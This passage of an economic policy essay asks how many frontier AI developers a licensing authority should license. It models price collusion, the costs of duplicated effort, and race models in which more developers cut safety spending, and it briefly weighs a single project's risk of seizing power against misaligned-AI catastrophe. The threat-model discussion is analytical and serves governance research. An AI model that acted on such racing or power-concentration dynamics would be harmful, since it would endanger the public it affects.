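The speed of response matters as much as the risk of displacement. The next table varies the response time while keeping the yearly risk fixed and leaving out growth and entry.

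| Chance of displacement within a year | Most firms that could collude, monthly response | Quarterly response | Yearly response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 42 | 11 |
| 34% | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| 76% | 8 | 3 | none |

The first column of results fits subscriptions best, because AI developers can change list prices within days. The last column fits contracts renewed once a year. The same authority could therefore need more than 20 licensees to rule out collusion on subscriptions and three to rule it out on yearly contracts.

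The formula also assumes that every seller sees every price cut. Suppose instead that sellers see only their own sales, and that demand vanishes in one quarter out of ten. If they respond to any bad quarter with a permanent price war, the chance of a bad quarter has the same effect as an equal chance of displacement. With ρ at 0.1, the largest group that could collude falls from eight to four.

Swings in demand that everyone can see also make collusion harder, because a seller can wait for a peak before undercutting. It then gains more than usual at once, while its later losses are only average. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if demand is equally likely to be a fraction ε above or below its average, the threshold for two sellers is

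δ* = (1 + ε) / (2 + ε).

With swings of 50 per cent, the threshold is 0.60 instead of 0.50. When ρ is 0.1, the same swings reduce the largest group that can sustain collusion from eight sellers to five. Ivaldi and colleagues add that regular cycles hinder collusion more than random swings do, because a seller who undercuts at the top of a cycle faces retaliation when there is less profit to lose.

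Other simplifications make the formula underestimate how many licences rivalry needs. If limited capacity leads firms to compete on quantity rather than price, larger groups can collude. An entrant may also join the collusive pattern instead of selling at cost. Differences in cost or quality, however, make collusion harder, because a stronger developer has less to fear from retaliation. Nobody has measured these effects for AI developers, so an authority could get almost any number from two to more than a hundred by choosing its inputs.

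### Why observed numbers are lower

Evidence from real sellers suggests much smaller numbers. In laboratory experiments, two sellers often collude, but groups of four or more rarely do unless they can talk to each other. Bresnahan and Reiss found that competition in the American towns they studied changed little once there were three to five firms. However, new firms could enter those markets, and the figure is not a threshold above which collusion stops.

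The formula determines whether a group that already colludes could continue, whereas experiments also test whether people can start. The formula implies that up to six sellers could keep colluding in Fonseca and Normann's markets, but groups of four and six charged very little unless they could talk.

The same experiment shows that collusion can also occur above the formula's limit. According to the formula, eight sellers should have been unable to sustain any collusion, but when they could talk, their average price was 55 out of a possible 100. People may keep a promise or trust one another for longer than profit alone would justify. Even if the formula's limit were eight, a licensing authority could not rely on it to rule out collusion among nine developers who were allowed to hold commercial discussions.

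Observed numbers are a better starting point than the formula because they reflect the difficulty of coordinating, which probably does more than impatience to prevent collusion. The formula is more useful for judging how a licence would change the market those numbers came from. If a regime slowed development, kept newcomers out and gave developers years to learn one another's habits, an authority would have reason to issue more licences than the laboratory results suggest. Neither the formula nor those results can show exactly how many more.

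### What another developer costs

Each additional developer at the frontier has to pay for its own training runs, staff and data centres, and much of its work repeats what its rivals have done. This cost can be compared with the benefit of more competition in the earlier quantity-setting example. The next table shows the gains per period when the firms do not collude, before subtracting the fixed cost of staying at the frontier.

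| Number of firms | Customers' gain | Profit per firm | Total gain to customers and firms | Added by the last firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,222 | 1,111 | 4,444 | 694 |
| 3 | 2,813 | 625 | 4,688 | 243 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 400 | 4,800 | 113 |
| 5 | 3,472 | 278 | 4,861 | 61 |
| 6 | 3,673 | 204 | 4,898 | 37 |

Suppose staying at the frontier costs each firm 200 a period. A fifth firm would still want a licence, because it would earn 278. But it would add only 61 to the combined gains of firms and customers, since most of its profit would come from customers it took from the other four. If everyone's gains counted equally, three firms would be best. A government that gave customers more weight than shareholders might still license a fifth, because customers would gain 272.

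The possibility of collusion strengthens the case for another licence. If three firms charged the monopoly price, the total gain would be only 3,750. A fourth firm that ended their collusion would raise it to 4,800, an increase of about five times the fourth firm's fixed cost. Suppose that either three firms would collude and four would not, or three would compete anyway. A fourth firm is then worth its cost if the first possibility has at least a 9 per cent chance. An authority could therefore reasonably pay for a fourth developer without believing that collusion among three was likely.

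The table leaves out innovation, and the effect of competition on innovation is disputed. A secure monopolist has little to gain from replacing a product that already earns a good profit, which helps explain why AT&T kept its answering machine off the market. But a company that expects rivals to copy an invention at once has little reason to pay to develop it. Forethought points out that a single project could be cheaper even in a market that could support two, but that competition might produce enough extra innovation to justify the duplicated spending. Some of the duplicated work is useful, since two developers may solve the same problem in different ways.

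Faster innovation is also a drawback if the government introduced licences to slow the most dangerous work. An authority would first have to decide whether it wants the extra developer to bring lower prices for existing models or better models sooner.

### How more developers can make a race more dangerous

The most serious objection to issuing more licences is that rivals may take less care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

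A further number, e, measures enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind a rival winning safely. When e is 1, it considers that as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, the chance of disaster is

1 − m / (en),

or zero if m is at least en. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win. A team that cuts its precautions bears the danger only if it wins, so with more rivals it expects to bear that danger less often. The extra chance of winning that it gets from a small cut stays the same.

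The results change when teams know their own skill or everyone's. The next table applies the paper's formulas with e set to 0.5. Dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in skill when m is 1, but for only a sixth of that difference when m is 6.

| Teams | m = 1, no team knows any skill level | m = 1, each knows its own | m = 1, each knows all | m = 6, each knows its own | m = 6, each knows all |
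|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 0.6% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

Adding teams makes disaster less likely only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows its own skill level but not the others'. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. AI developers know a lot about one another's models, so their situation is closer to the columns in which each team knows all the skill levels. In those columns, adding teams always makes disaster more likely.

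The model assumes that one team wins outright and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but licensed developers would sell competing systems for years, and any of them could cause harm. In the evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group is also more likely to include at least one team that ignores safety and wins the race. If each developer had an independent 10 per cent chance of behaving that way, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19 per cent with two developers and 34 per cent with four.

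The teams also choose their own precautions. If a regulator could enforce a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10 per cent with any number of teams. The danger from additional licences therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator can enforce safety conditions on the licence holders.

Newer models let developers choose how fast to go, and most also imply that fewer developers would be better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI's arrival to do them more harm than good. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this happens because a firm would suffer from a rival's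 catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a similar race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Gan starts with a scenario in which three developers take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, then changes the number of developers.

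With two developers, the period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 per cent. With four or five, it lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent. A fifth developer makes no difference because four already spend as much of their computing power on research as the model allows. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from another scenario, so these figures are useful only for comparing different numbers of developers. Even that comparison depends on how much danger each additional developer brings. Gan's main version assumes that the industry's total danger at any given speed is the same however many developers there are.

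If a common rule set every developer's speed to maximise their joint payoff, the risk would drop to 6 per cent and, in the main version of Gan's model, would not depend on the number of developers. That rule would make the period last 69 months, which governments and companies might not accept. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a risk of 47 per cent. It also raises the share of computing power available to customers from 45 to 87 per cent. Gan cautions that this does not prove customers would be better off, because the model has no prices and better AI models would arrive later.

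A licensing authority that controlled speed and safety directly could thus issue more licences to keep prices down with little loss of safety. If it controlled neither, each additional licence could make the race more dangerous. Voluntary restraint by one developer would be a poor substitute for such control. In Gan's model, when one of three developers slows to the speed set by the common rule, risk falls only 27 per cent as much as it would if all three did.

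As with prices, the outcome depends on how quickly firms learn what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other also stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. The argument that both stop extends to more than two firms, provided that every firm sees each stop immediately and trusts the others to respond sensibly.

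The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is safest, comes from what developers learn in each model and when. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn about skill before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn that a rival has stopped while they can still react. A regulator could therefore announce promptly that a developer had paused but keep the abilities of its unreleased models confidential. The announcement would also help developers sustain a tacit slowdown for profit, so it should come with an independent account of the danger that justified the pause.

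### One project instead of several

If each additional developer intensifies racing, a government might prefer to have only one. In a 2024 Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western AGI project with several.

They expect a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still race one another, and a government could also limit racing among several companies by regulating them. The effect on competition with China is less clear. Combining all Western computing power could increase the American lead, which would leave more time for a pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own projects. Pausing would also be politically harder for a project created to beat China.

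Security is just as uncertain. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance each year of losing a model to thieves, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 10 per cent with two developers and 19 per cent with four. A thief needs to succeed only once, so the least secure licensee would matter most. A single project could put all its resources into one defence, but it would attract more determined attacks and, if large enough, might have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects. A government could also provide or require strong security for every licensee.

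Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly about the power a single project would have, since no competitor could expose its misconduct and it would have no commercial need to sell its best systems to outsiders. They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but stress that they are very unsure. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many others do. Someone who thought the chance was much higher could accept most of their analysis and still choose a single project.

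That person could also make a strong case from the economics of collusion. Two or three licensees might collude on the price of existing models, which are easy to compare, and still race to build the next one, because rivals cannot retaliate effectively against a firm with a lasting lead. The public would then pay a monopoly price and still face the dangers of a race. A government could instead run one secure project, regulate its prices like a water company's, and slow development whenever the evidence justified it, without having to persuade any competitor.

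The case for a single licensee depends on the government continuing to restrain a project that might become more powerful than any company in history. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan strong enough to guarantee this. High prices are also easier to correct than a seizure of power, so the risk of collusion among several licensees is a weak reason to license only one. The danger of a race is a better reason, but judging by the models, enforceable rules on speed and safety could remove much of that danger while leaving several companies in business.

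Forethought also describes an arrangement between the two, in which one project would train the most powerful models and test their safety, then share models close to the frontier with many companies that adapt and sell them. The government could then limit dangerous training to one site and still have dozens of competing sellers. Those sellers would still depend on the project for their main input, so someone would have to regulate what it charged them and whether it held back its better models.

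### Measures other than another licence

An authority that wanted more rivalry without another training run could change how the existing developers compete.

A regulator could protect a maverick. If one seller with plenty of capacity always priced at cost, the others could not sustain a high price for the same product, however many there were. In the basic formula, no number of ordinary licensees offers the same protection. But companies change, as Meta did, and one that is impatient for profit may also be less patient with safety work. A public developer might remain a maverick for longer. The University of Chicago reports that a government project designed to put safety first could encourage private developers to be more cautious. If it also sold access at cost, it would limit their prices. It would need models good enough for customers to want, and another frontier project would add to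 the costs of duplication and security.

Limiting cross-ownership would achieve less but would take little effort. In the earlier example, the stakes of Microsoft, Amazon and Google made five licensees equivalent to about 4.4 independent firms, so removing those stakes would add the equivalent of about 0.6 firms. It could also reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk falls when teams mind less about a rival winning, and a team may mind less if it owns part of that rival. An authority could keep that benefit by allowing passive investments but banning any influence over a rival's prices or releases.

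Large, infrequent public contracts are better at breaking collusion when companies might not survive. With interest at 10 per cent and no risk of displacement, the profit from a contract must exceed ten years of the industry's other profits to break collusion between two developers. If the chance of displacement is 34 per cent a year, about a year and a half of those profits is enough, or about six months with four developers. Few governments buy that much from AI developers today. Several governments, or a government and its hospitals and universities, could buy together, but the winner might then get so far ahead that the losers could not compete for the next contract.

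Sharing technology could also replace an additional licence. Forethought suggests requiring a leading project to sell cheap access to models close to the frontier, or to sell other projects the trained parameters of models built with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. Either would give customers an alternative and limit how far one developer could pull ahead. But sharing would also make collusion easier, because the developers would be more alike and less likely to drive one another out. Selling parameters would also create more copies to protect from theft.

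Finally, the authority could review the number of licences regularly instead of trying to get it right at the start. It might issue four and say in advance what would lead it to add a fifth, such as price increases that several developers matched although their costs had not risen, or cheaper models that all of them had ready but none released. France's fourth mobile operator shows that a late entrant can end such behaviour even after years. An AI entrant would probably need longer to become a serious competitor, so the authority would have to keep at least one qualified applicant close to the frontier.

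Reducing the number of licences would be harder than adding one. A developer that lost its licence would leave behind data centres built for frontier training and experienced staff whom its rivals could hire. The authority therefore has a reason to start near the lower end of the range that rivalry seems to need, provided it can add a licence later. If existing licensees could block new ones through lobbying or lawsuits, it would be safer to issue the extra licence at the start.
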